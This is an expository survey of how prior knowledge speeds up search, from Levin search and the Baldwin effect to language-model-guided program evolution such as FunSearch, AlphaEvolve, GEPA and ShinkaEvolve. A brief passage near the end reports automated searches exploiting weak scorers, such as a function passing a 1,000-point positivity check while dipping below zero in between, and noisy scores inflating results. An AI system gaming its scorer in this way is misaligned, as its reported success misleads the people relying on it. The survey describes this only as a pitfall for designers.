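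The factor 1/P can still be enormous. If a program runs for one second but takes 40 bits to write down, Levin's search may need 35,000 years to find it. If reusing parts from earlier problems shortens the program to 20 bits, the search takes 12 days.

### When the knowledge is wrong

If a method never tries strings that start with 1, and the best string does, it will never find that string, however many evaluations it makes. A less rigid method might start 99% of its draws with 0. Compared with uniform sampling, its search is 1.98 times shorter if the best string starts with 0 and 50 times longer if it starts with 1. The table shows what happens when a method favors one value in this way for each of ten digits.

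| Wrong bets out of ten | Length of the search compared with no knowledge |
|---|---|
| 0 | 926 times shorter |
| 1 | 9 times shorter |
| 2 | 11 times longer |
| 3 | 1,050 times longer |

A method can gain nothing from a hint even if it follows the hint as often as the hint is right. Suppose a hint about the first digit of a binary string is right 90% of the time, and the method follows it in 90% of its draws. When the hint is right, the search takes 0.56 times as long as it would without the hint, and when it is wrong, five times as long. Weighted by how often each case occurs, these average to 1, so the hint saves nothing. Following the hint in 75% of draws is the best choice and saves 20%. A method that never repeats a candidate and first tries all the strings that agree with the hint saves 40% compared with a non-repeating search that has no hint.

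To limit the damage from wrong knowledge, we can spend half the evaluations on uniform sampling and half on the informed method. However wrong the knowledge is, the search then takes at most twice as long as either method alone, which is a loss of at most one bit. If uniform sampling gets only a tenth of the evaluations, the search takes at most 11% longer than the informed method alone, but wrong knowledge can make it take ten times as long as uniform sampling.

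This protection is of little use on 64-digit strings. Uniform sampling at a million evaluations a second takes about 585,000 years, and the guarantee is only to take at most twice that. It makes more sense to split the evaluations between two informed methods. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* gives the example of searching a tree of possibilities. Breadth-first search, which goes level by level, is often better than depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end. But breadth-first search can fill the computer's memory, and moving data to disk can then slow it by a factor of 10,000. Running both in parallel takes at most twice as long as running the better one alone. Someone unsure whether a landscape suits evolutionary search or random restarts can split the evaluations in the same way.

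### One problem, six states of knowledge

The table applies the exchange rate to a search for one particular 64-digit string. The rows differ in what information the score gives and what knowledge is built into the method.

| What the search has | Evaluations | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|
| A score that shows only whether the string is right | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0 |
| The same score, and half of the digits | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 32 |
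| Points for each finished block of eight digits, with unknown block positions | 6,549 | 51.3 |
| The same points, and a report of which block is finished | 696 | 54.6 |
| One point for each correct digit | At most 65 | 58 |
| The answer | 1 | 64 |

The third and fourth rows give the Royal Road figures for random-mutation hill climbing and the idealised genetic algorithm. The method in the fifth row scores one string, then flips each digit in turn and keeps any flip that raises the score.

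Partial credit saves 51 bits without revealing any digit, because it makes each evaluation more informative. A score that shows only right or wrong is almost always "wrong", which reveals almost nothing. A count of correct digits has 65 possible values, so one evaluation can reveal up to 6 bits. Even with this score, no method can guarantee identifying the string in fewer than 11 evaluations.

The method also has to use the partial credit. Random sampling would still take 1.8 × 10¹⁹ evaluations to find the best string on the Royal Road function, and steepest-ascent hill climbing never found it.

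### Where the knowledge goes

Radcliffe and Surry's *Fundamental Limitations on Search Algorithms* (1995) describes a search algorithm as a combination of a representation, a set of moves and a sampling strategy. A designer can put knowledge into any of these, and the starting distribution, part of the sampling strategy, is often the easiest place. For the 38-atom cluster, relaxing densely packed random clusters instead of loose ones was worth about seven bits. A designer can also put knowledge into the moves. In the earlier example of a good candidate, choosing a neighbour instead of a random string raised the chance of an improvement from 2.8% to 9.1%, which is worth 1.7 bits at each step.

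The choice of representation determines what a simple move changes. Radcliffe and Surry give the example of points in space, which we can describe by Cartesian coordinates or by a distance and angles. The search depends on whether its moves change x, y and z or the distance and angles, not on how the computer stores the points. Suppose the good points in a plane all lie about 5 units from the centre, and the search is at (3, 4). A move that changes only the angle stays on the circle of good points, while a move that changes only x can leave it.

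They also compared four representations of the travelling salesman problem. One records each city's position in the tour, two record the legs between cities, one with direction and one without, and the "corner" representation records the legs on both sides of a city. For each representation, they fixed some parts of a tour at random, filled in the rest many times, and measured how much the tour length varied. It varied least with corners. This makes sense because a corner fixes the lengths of two legs, while a city's position alone fixes none. They then ran the same algorithms with each representation, and most did better when the variation was lower.

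If the variation is low enough, the score is close to a sum of separate contributions from the parts, and the problem becomes easy for a hill climber too. Radcliffe and Surry expect evolutionary algorithms to beat enumeration on such problems but lose to simple hill climbers. Sophisticated methods should do best somewhere between a perfect representation and a random one. So a designer who learns enough about a problem to find a perfect representation may not need a population.

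### Learning within a lifetime

A search can also gain partial credit by letting each candidate improve itself before it is scored. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated organisms with 20 possible brain connections. An organism benefits only if all 20 are right, so the fitness landscape is flat except for a single spike. Without learning, evolution can do no better than guess among 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations.

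Each connection has a gene that is 1, 0 or ?. A 1 sets the connection correctly, a 0 sets it wrongly, and a ? leaves it to learning. On each learning trial, the organism sets all its ? connections at random, and it stops when it finds the right combination. The population has 1,000 organisms with up to 1,000 trials each. At the start, a quarter of the genes are 1, a quarter are 0 and half are ?. Organisms that learn sooner have more offspring, but the offspring inherit the genes, not the learned settings.

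*The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (Fontanari and Santos, 2017) gives the fitness of an organism that succeeds on trial g as 1 + 19(1 − g/1,000). An organism born with all 20 connections right scores 20, and one that never succeeds scores 1.

| Genes set to ?, with no 0s | Average trials needed | Fitness after that many trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 20 |
| 1 | 2 | 19.96 |
| 5 | 32 | 19.4 |
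| 8 | 256 | 15.1 |

The spike now has a slope around it, which selection can climb. In a typical run, the 0s disappeared from the population within about 20 generations, or 20,000 organisms. Evolution without learning never solved the same problem, partly because even if an organism with the right genes appears, crossover with almost any other organism breaks up the combination.

Learning reduces the number of organisms needed much more than the number of evaluations. One generation of 1,000 organisms uses nearly a million learning trials, about as many as there are combinations. We calculate from the starting frequencies that the first generation contains a successful learner about 43% of the time, whereas a million random guesses would find the right combination about 61% of the time. Learning therefore doesn't reduce the number of trials needed for the first success, but it makes the success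 heritable, because the learner passes on genes with no 0s. Hinton and Nowlan argue for learning because a learning trial takes much less time and energy than producing a new organism.

The table also shows why learning can stall. An organism with one ? is almost as fit as one with none, so selection to replace the last few is weak. Fontanari and Santos argue that the original simulation showed only that selection favours the ability to learn. To test whether the learned behaviour becomes innate (the *Baldwin effect*), they ran the simulation until all the organisms had identical genes. All 20 genes became 1 in 16.7% of runs with learning, compared with an estimated one run in 11 million without it. The successful runs took 2,026 generations on average, or about two million organisms, which is more than the number of combinations. Fewer learning trials would have worked better, because easy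 learning hides the difference between good genes and nearly good ones. They estimate that the best number of trials for 20 genes is about 2⁸, or 256.

Processes other than learning can also supply the slope. In *Cooperation as well as learning*, Houghton (2024) replaced learning with random groups of four. A group succeeds if, for each of the 20 properties, at least one member has the right gene. The average number of right genes rose quickly from 6 to 16, then slowed because groups with 16 right genes per member already succeed 97% of the time.

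### Training or searching

A game-playing program can improve by training on more practice games or by searching more at each move. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far one can replace the other, using about 200 versions of AlphaZero trained on the board game Hex. AlphaZero learns by playing against itself and searches a tree of possible moves. On a 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training computation replaced about fifteen times as much search during play, down to a minimum of one position per move.

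Jones had assumed that computation during play would help much more than the same amount of computation in training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. Jones then settled on the explanation that search during play has to improve only the current move, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise.

Training replaces computation used when answering at a different rate in language models. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models in 2024 and 2025. On a mathematics competition, using 100 times as much computation to answer each question raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times the computation to match a 100-fold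 increase when answering. Ordinary training on text does better. Ord cites Jones for the rule that 100 times the training replaces about 1,000 times the computation when answering, though Jones's own figure for Hex implies that it replaces 15², or 225, times.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but cautions that the 10,000 figure comes from a few points on charts with little detail about the axes. Better training algorithms can also change the slope. In one comparison, a newer algorithm gained more than twice as much as GRPO from the same increase in computation.

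Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, studied how to divide a computing budget when a model can try each question k times and only one attempt has to be right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A smaller model has a lower p but can make more attempts with the same computation. They compared two models that used equal computation for training and equal computation for answering, on a test that asks for the last word of a passage. A model with 37 million parameters solved 49.9% of the questions with 27 attempts at each. A model with 455 million parameters, close to the size that standard training rules recommend, solved 27.3% with about two attempts at each. All the models in the study had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple.

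Extra attempts help less as tasks get harder. A 90% chance of success takes 22 attempts if p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.1, but 2,302 if p is 0.001. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds the same pattern in a mathematical model in which a judge picks the best of several answers. More attempts are a better use of computation than more training if the judge is good and the task is easy enough.

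Training also runs into diminishing returns. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) compares three late stages of one training run. With 64 searches per move, the program's rating rose by 16 points between the first stage and the last. With 400 searches, it made no lasting gain. Each rating comes from only 100 games and has an error of about 30 points, so the 16-point rise may be due to chance. Using 400 searches instead of 64 added more than 300 points at every stage, although the program faced opponents of different strengths in the two settings.

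### When does learning repay its cost?

Suppose a problem takes S evaluations without prior knowledge, and learning b useful bits takes L evaluations. The evaluations saved add up to L after L/(S(1 − 2⁻ᵇ)) problems. If S is 10,000 and L is a million, that takes 200 problems with one bit, just over 100 with ten bits, and almost exactly 100 with twenty. Beyond the first few bits, extra knowledge hardly reduces the number of problems needed, unless the search would otherwise be too long to run.

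The same calculation applies to Hex. Suppose the original training run takes as much computation as the search for a million moves. Ten times as much training adds computation equal to the search for nine million moves, but it cuts the search on each later move by 14/15, so it saves computation overall after about 9.6 million moves. The extra training is therefore worthwhile for a program that will play millions of games, but a single tournament has too few moves to justify it, and a program built for one should rely on search.

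The formula assumes that later problems resemble the ones used for learning. For Levin-style search, Achille and Soatto (2025) prove in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* that the largest possible speed-up from past data, measured in bits, equals the information that the data share with the solution. Data on unrelated problems therefore give no speed-up. The speed-up in bits also can't exceed the length of the shortest program that generates the problems. If that program is 20 bits long, practice can speed up the search by at most a factor of about a million.

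Schmidhuber's program first spent about 0.3 days learning to write any number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. Within a few days, it then found a general solution to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move a stack of disks between pegs. The solution handles 30 disks, which takes more than a billion moves. Reusing code from the first task sped up the search by a factor of 1,000, or about ten bits.

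Schmidhuber warns that solving one problem can slow the search for a solution to the next if the method raises the probability of similar solutions too much. The program limits this slowdown by spending half its time on extensions of its latest successful solution and the other half on fresh programs. If the old solution doesn't help, the search takes about twice as long as one that tries only fresh programs.

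### Active information and evolution

In 2009 the mathematician William Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks named this kind of measure *active information*. If blind search succeeds with probability p and another method succeeds with probability q on the same budget, the method's active information is log₂(q/p), which is a sound way to record its advantage over blind search. On the Royal Road function, half of the hill climber's runs succeeded within 5,775 evaluations. Blind search succeeds within that budget with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the hill climber has about 50 bits of active information.

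Dembski and Marks then argued in *The Search for a Search* (2010) that finding a good method takes at least as many bits of information as the method saves. If the methods in a collection have an average chance of success p, at most a fraction p/q of them can succeed with probability q or more, because otherwise the average would exceed p. If p is 1/1,000 and q is 1/2, at most one method in 500 is that good, so finding one at random takes about nine bits, as many as it saves. They applied this to biology and argued that natural selection works only because it draws on information already present in the environment. Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design, concludes that the information must ultimately come from an intelligent source.

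The inequality is correct, but it describes methods picked at random from a collection that does no better than blind search on average. The mathematician Olle Häggström argued in 2007 that a uniform distribution is a modelling assumption and needs evidence like any other. If nature had drawn its fitness landscape uniformly from all possible ones, a single mutation would be as harmful as replacing the whole genome with a random one. But every child is born with several dozen new mutations, and most of them do little or no harm. Small genetic changes usually have small effects, which is the kind of structure that lets local search work.

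Wolpert had already reviewed Dembski's earlier book, *No Free Lunch* (2002), which used the theorem to attack evolutionary theory. He described the argument as "written in jello" because Dembski never specified the biological process precisely enough to test. He also pointed out that the theorem assumes a fixed objective function, whereas species change one another's fitness landscapes as they evolve. Wolpert and Macready later proved that some methods do better than others on average in certain problems where competitors evolve together. Active information doesn't account for these changing landscapes either, since it measures the chance of hitting a fixed target.

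Dembski and Marks could reply that a world in which small changes have small effects is itself improbable and needs explaining. They would need a probability distribution over possible worlds to call it improbable, and we have observed only one world.

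## Does a language model make evolutionary search more efficient?

A language model makes evolutionary search more efficient mainly by proposing better changes than random mutation would. The population contributes less, and on some tasks simpler methods perform as well as evolutionary search.

In this kind of search, each candidate is a text, usually a computer program or a *prompt* (the instructions given to a language model). A language model rewrites the text, an ordinary program scores the result, and the search keeps the better versions in a population. The score has no usable gradient with respect to the text, because deleting one bracket can stop a program from running.

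A language model uses knowledge from its training when it proposes edits. Suppose an improvement requires inserting ten particular characters in a particular place. Typing ten characters at random from a set of 100 produces them once in 10²⁰ tries on average. If a model trained on code proposes the same edit once in 100 tries, its training has made the edit 10¹⁸ times more likely, a gain of about 60 bits.

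Older methods for evolving programs did better than random typing because they used hand-written rules for changing code. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, point out that such rules are hard to design and must suit the problem. Their system, FunSearch, uses a language model instead. They think the model uses little information about the problem, and describe it as a source of varied, valid programs that occasionally contain an interesting idea.

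### One round of the search

FunSearch evolves a single function of up to 20 lines. Its successor at Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve, can evolve whole files with hundreds of lines. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe what the user has to provide: a scoring program, and a working first version of the code with markers around the parts that may change. The system then repeats these steps:

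1. Pick a parent program from the database, along with a few other good programs as inspiration.
2. Write a prompt that contains these programs, their scores, and any background the user has supplied.
3. Ask a language model for changes, in the form of passages to find and passages to replace them with.
4. Apply the changes to the parent to make a child.
5. Run the child on a series of increasingly hard tests, and drop it if it does badly on an early one.
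6. Store the child and its scores in the database.

Step 1 is selection, and step 3 combines mutation with recombination, since the model is given several programs at once. AlphaEvolve uses a fast model for most proposals and a stronger one for occasional better ones.

The database also has to keep the programs varied, so FunSearch splits its population into *islands* that evolve separately. Every four hours it clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each one from the best program of a surviving island. According to *EvoMaestro* (2026), all existing systems of this kind use the same basic loop, and many use islands.

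### Two results

FunSearch's best-known result concerns *cap sets*. There are 6,561 lists of eight digits in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2, and a cap set is a collection of these lists in which no three lie on a line. FunSearch evolved only a function that gives each list a priority. A fixed program then went through the lists in order of priority and added each one that didn't complete a line. With about a million samples from the model, FunSearch raised the largest known cap set from 496 lists to 512. Only 4 of 140 runs found a set of 512.

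AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous method of this kind needed 49 and had been the record for 56 years. The saving grows when the method is applied to blocks within blocks, so multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes 255 million multiplications instead of 282 million. AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of model samples rather than millions, and it reached the winning program through 15 successive changes.

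Researchers have since extended both results. *X-evolve* (2025) searches for larger versions of the building blocks that FunSearch used to study cap sets in many dimensions. Its language model writes programs that leave some choices open. One program covered about 10¹⁵ possible solutions, which a separate algorithm searched without further model calls. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) studies the exponent rather than small matrices. The exponent measures how fast the amount of computation grows as matrices become very large.

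### What counts as an evaluation?

When the programs being tested are themselves searches, counting them understates how much searching was done. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applies AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. For most of them, each candidate was a search program with a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. One program can try millions of constructions in that time, so a run with a thousand programs may evaluate a billion. The language model is slow, but it runs only once per program.

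The inner search often uses gradients. For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve started from a standard gradient method, and the scoring program ran each version from many random starting points. The score included the fraction of starts that reached the lowest number of multiplications, which is the success probability p in the restart calculation. Evolution therefore still relied on repeated gradient runs, but searched for a version that succeeded more often. One of the changes it kept was extra noise in the gradient.

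Searching over programs also favours solutions with short descriptions. One of FunSearch's constructions consists of 237,984 lists of digits, but the program that generates it is only a few lines long. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that this helps a search avoid the many irregular local maxima that no short program produces.

### Evolving prompts

The same loop can improve a prompt while leaving the model's parameters alone. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, compared this with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that evolution strategies also compete with. GEPA works on systems that call a language model one or more times, each call with its own prompt:

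1. Choose a candidate system and run it on a few training questions.
2. Collect the model's reasoning, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages.
3. Show these to a language model, and ask it to work out what went wrong and rewrite one of the prompts.
4. Run the new version on the same questions. If it scores higher, test it on a validation set and add it to the population.

In step 1, GEPA doesn't simply choose the candidate with the best average. Suppose three prompts have these scores on three validation questions:

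| Prompt | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.63 |

A greedy search would always start from B. GEPA picks A two-thirds of the time because A is best on two questions, and B one-third of the time because B is best on one. It never picks C, which is best on none. This keeps A's strengths in the population even though its average is lower than B's.

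Across six tasks, including multi-step question answering, mathematics and following instructions, GEPA beat GRPO by 6% on average and by up to 20%. GRPO used 24,000 *rollouts*, or scored attempts at a question, while GEPA used as few as about 700, or 35 times fewer. Much of the saving probably comes from GEPA's use of written feedback, such as an error message that can point to the line that failed. GRPO learns only from each attempt's score.

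The comparison counts rollouts but not the model calls that rewrite prompts. Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects give GRPO up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts, so GRPO might have caught up with more rollouts. Because GEPA differs from GRPO in its feedback as well as its population, the result doesn't show how much the population contributed.

### How much does the population add?

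Researchers measure how much the population contributes by giving the same budget to a method without one. Novikov and colleagues tested a version that repeatedly showed the model the same initial program instead of its own best results. On matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem, this version did significantly worse than the full method for the same amount of computation. *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design* (2024) tested four evolutionary methods on four problems with nine language models, and also concluded that evolutionary search matters.

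Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, compared search with a population against simple refinement. The task was to pack 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible, and their system beat AlphaEvolve's result within 150 evaluations. They tried three ways of choosing the parent program. Always using the initial program did worst. Always using the best program so far, which is hill climbing, improved quickly and then stalled. Favouring good programs with few children kept improving throughout.

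A more recent test had a similar result with a small model. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) evolved programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between groups of users. Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals. Evolution used 16 proposals for first drafts and 48 for mutations, and it kept improving, while repeated prompting gained little after the first few drafts.

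*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against using a population. It compares ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with $20 of model calls for each method on each problem. The first method draws independent programs from the model and keeps the best. The second, sequential sampling, generates programs in rounds and shows the model earlier programs that ran without errors, chosen at random rather than by score.

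The table shows five of the problems. Higher is better on all of them, and AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget.

| Problem | Independent samples | Sequential sampling | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8955 | 0.8962 |
| Heilbronn triangles | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
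| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |
| Spheres touching a central sphere, 11 dimensions | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. On ten programming-contest problems, where each method generated 50 programs, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine-learning competitions, sequential sampling beat AIDE, the evolutionary system used there, on six. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE on only two, so building on earlier programs helped in these competitions even though selecting the best ones didn't.

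These results are consistent with those of Lange and colleagues, since independent sampling also did worst on circle packing. They suggest that circle packing, a standard demonstration for such systems, is one of the problems that suit population-based search. But Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so small differences may be due to chance. ShinkaEvolve also may not be the strongest evolutionary system to compare against, since *CodeEvolve* (2025) beat it on six of nine problems with a matched budget.

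A budget of $20 may also be too small to show what a population can do. On the sphere problem, all three methods scored far below AlphaEvolve's 593. Gideoni and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold for larger budgets. They cite a 2026 study in which a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems, with experiments that cost hundreds of dollars each.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 runs of four evolutionary systems, each with 100 rounds. On mathematical problems, the best program typically descended from the first in only six steps, so most rounds went into branches that did not lead to the best program. About 30% of the lines of code the model added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage.

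They also took programs from the middle of runs and adjusted only the numerical constants, using Bayesian optimisation with 24 evaluations. For 13 of 15 programs, this matched or beat the best score of the whole run. In one case, the run's best score was 0.521 and the tuned program scored 0.886. The later rounds of these runs were mostly tuning constants, which a standard method does with fewer evaluations. Evolution had still found the program structure that the tuning started from.

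A population therefore seems most useful when a good program needs several successive structural changes and no single draft contains them all, as with the 15 changes behind the matrix result. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (November 2026) may be another example. It evolves programs that select what information an AI agent keeps as it works. The first draft was usable in only 2 of 10 families of tasks, and all later improvements came from the evolutionary search. But a single first draft is a weak baseline, and 50 independent drafts might have produced some of the same gains.

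### When the model, the user or the scorer does the work

Reformulating a problem can improve the result more than searching within the original formulation. For one inequality, AlphaEvolve lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three of Gideoni and colleagues' methods matched it. When they rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly 20 times as large.

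Hints in the prompt also affect the results. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert advice, such as placing circles of different sizes and paying attention to the corners. It reached its published result in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. If only one method in a comparison gets such advice, the difference in results partly reflects the advice.

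Georgiev and colleagues saw a larger effect on *Nikodym sets*. A Nikodym set is a set of points on a finite grid that contains, for every point on the grid, almost all of some line through that point. The aim is to leave out as many points as possible. When they told AlphaEvolve how small a set was known to be possible, but not how to build it, it found much smaller sets than it had without this information. On a grid of 10,201 by 10,201, the number of points left out rises from on the order of 100,000 to about a million.

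A stronger model helps more on harder problems. On an inequality that is quick to evaluate, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as one that cost 15 to 30 times as much per token, so the cheap model cost less overall. On Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

The scorer has to give partial credit, as the Royal Road functions do. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues scored the distances between cylinders and got better results than they would have expected from counting the pairs that touch. The scorer must also be hard to exploit. If a function has to be positive everywhere but the scorer checks only 1,000 points, the search may find a function that dips below zero between them.

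Noise in the scores can make a search look successful when it isn't. Suppose 50 candidates are equally good, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. The highest of the 50 scores will typically be about 9 points too high. Gideoni and colleagues found this pattern in systems that evolve ways of combining several model calls to answer competition mathematics questions. The evolved designs lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on new questions, and did worse than asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. Retesting the most promising fifth of the candidates and choosing among them more carefully largely fixed the problem.

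Evaluation counts rarely include the work of preparing a good scorer. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem, but the experts described in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.
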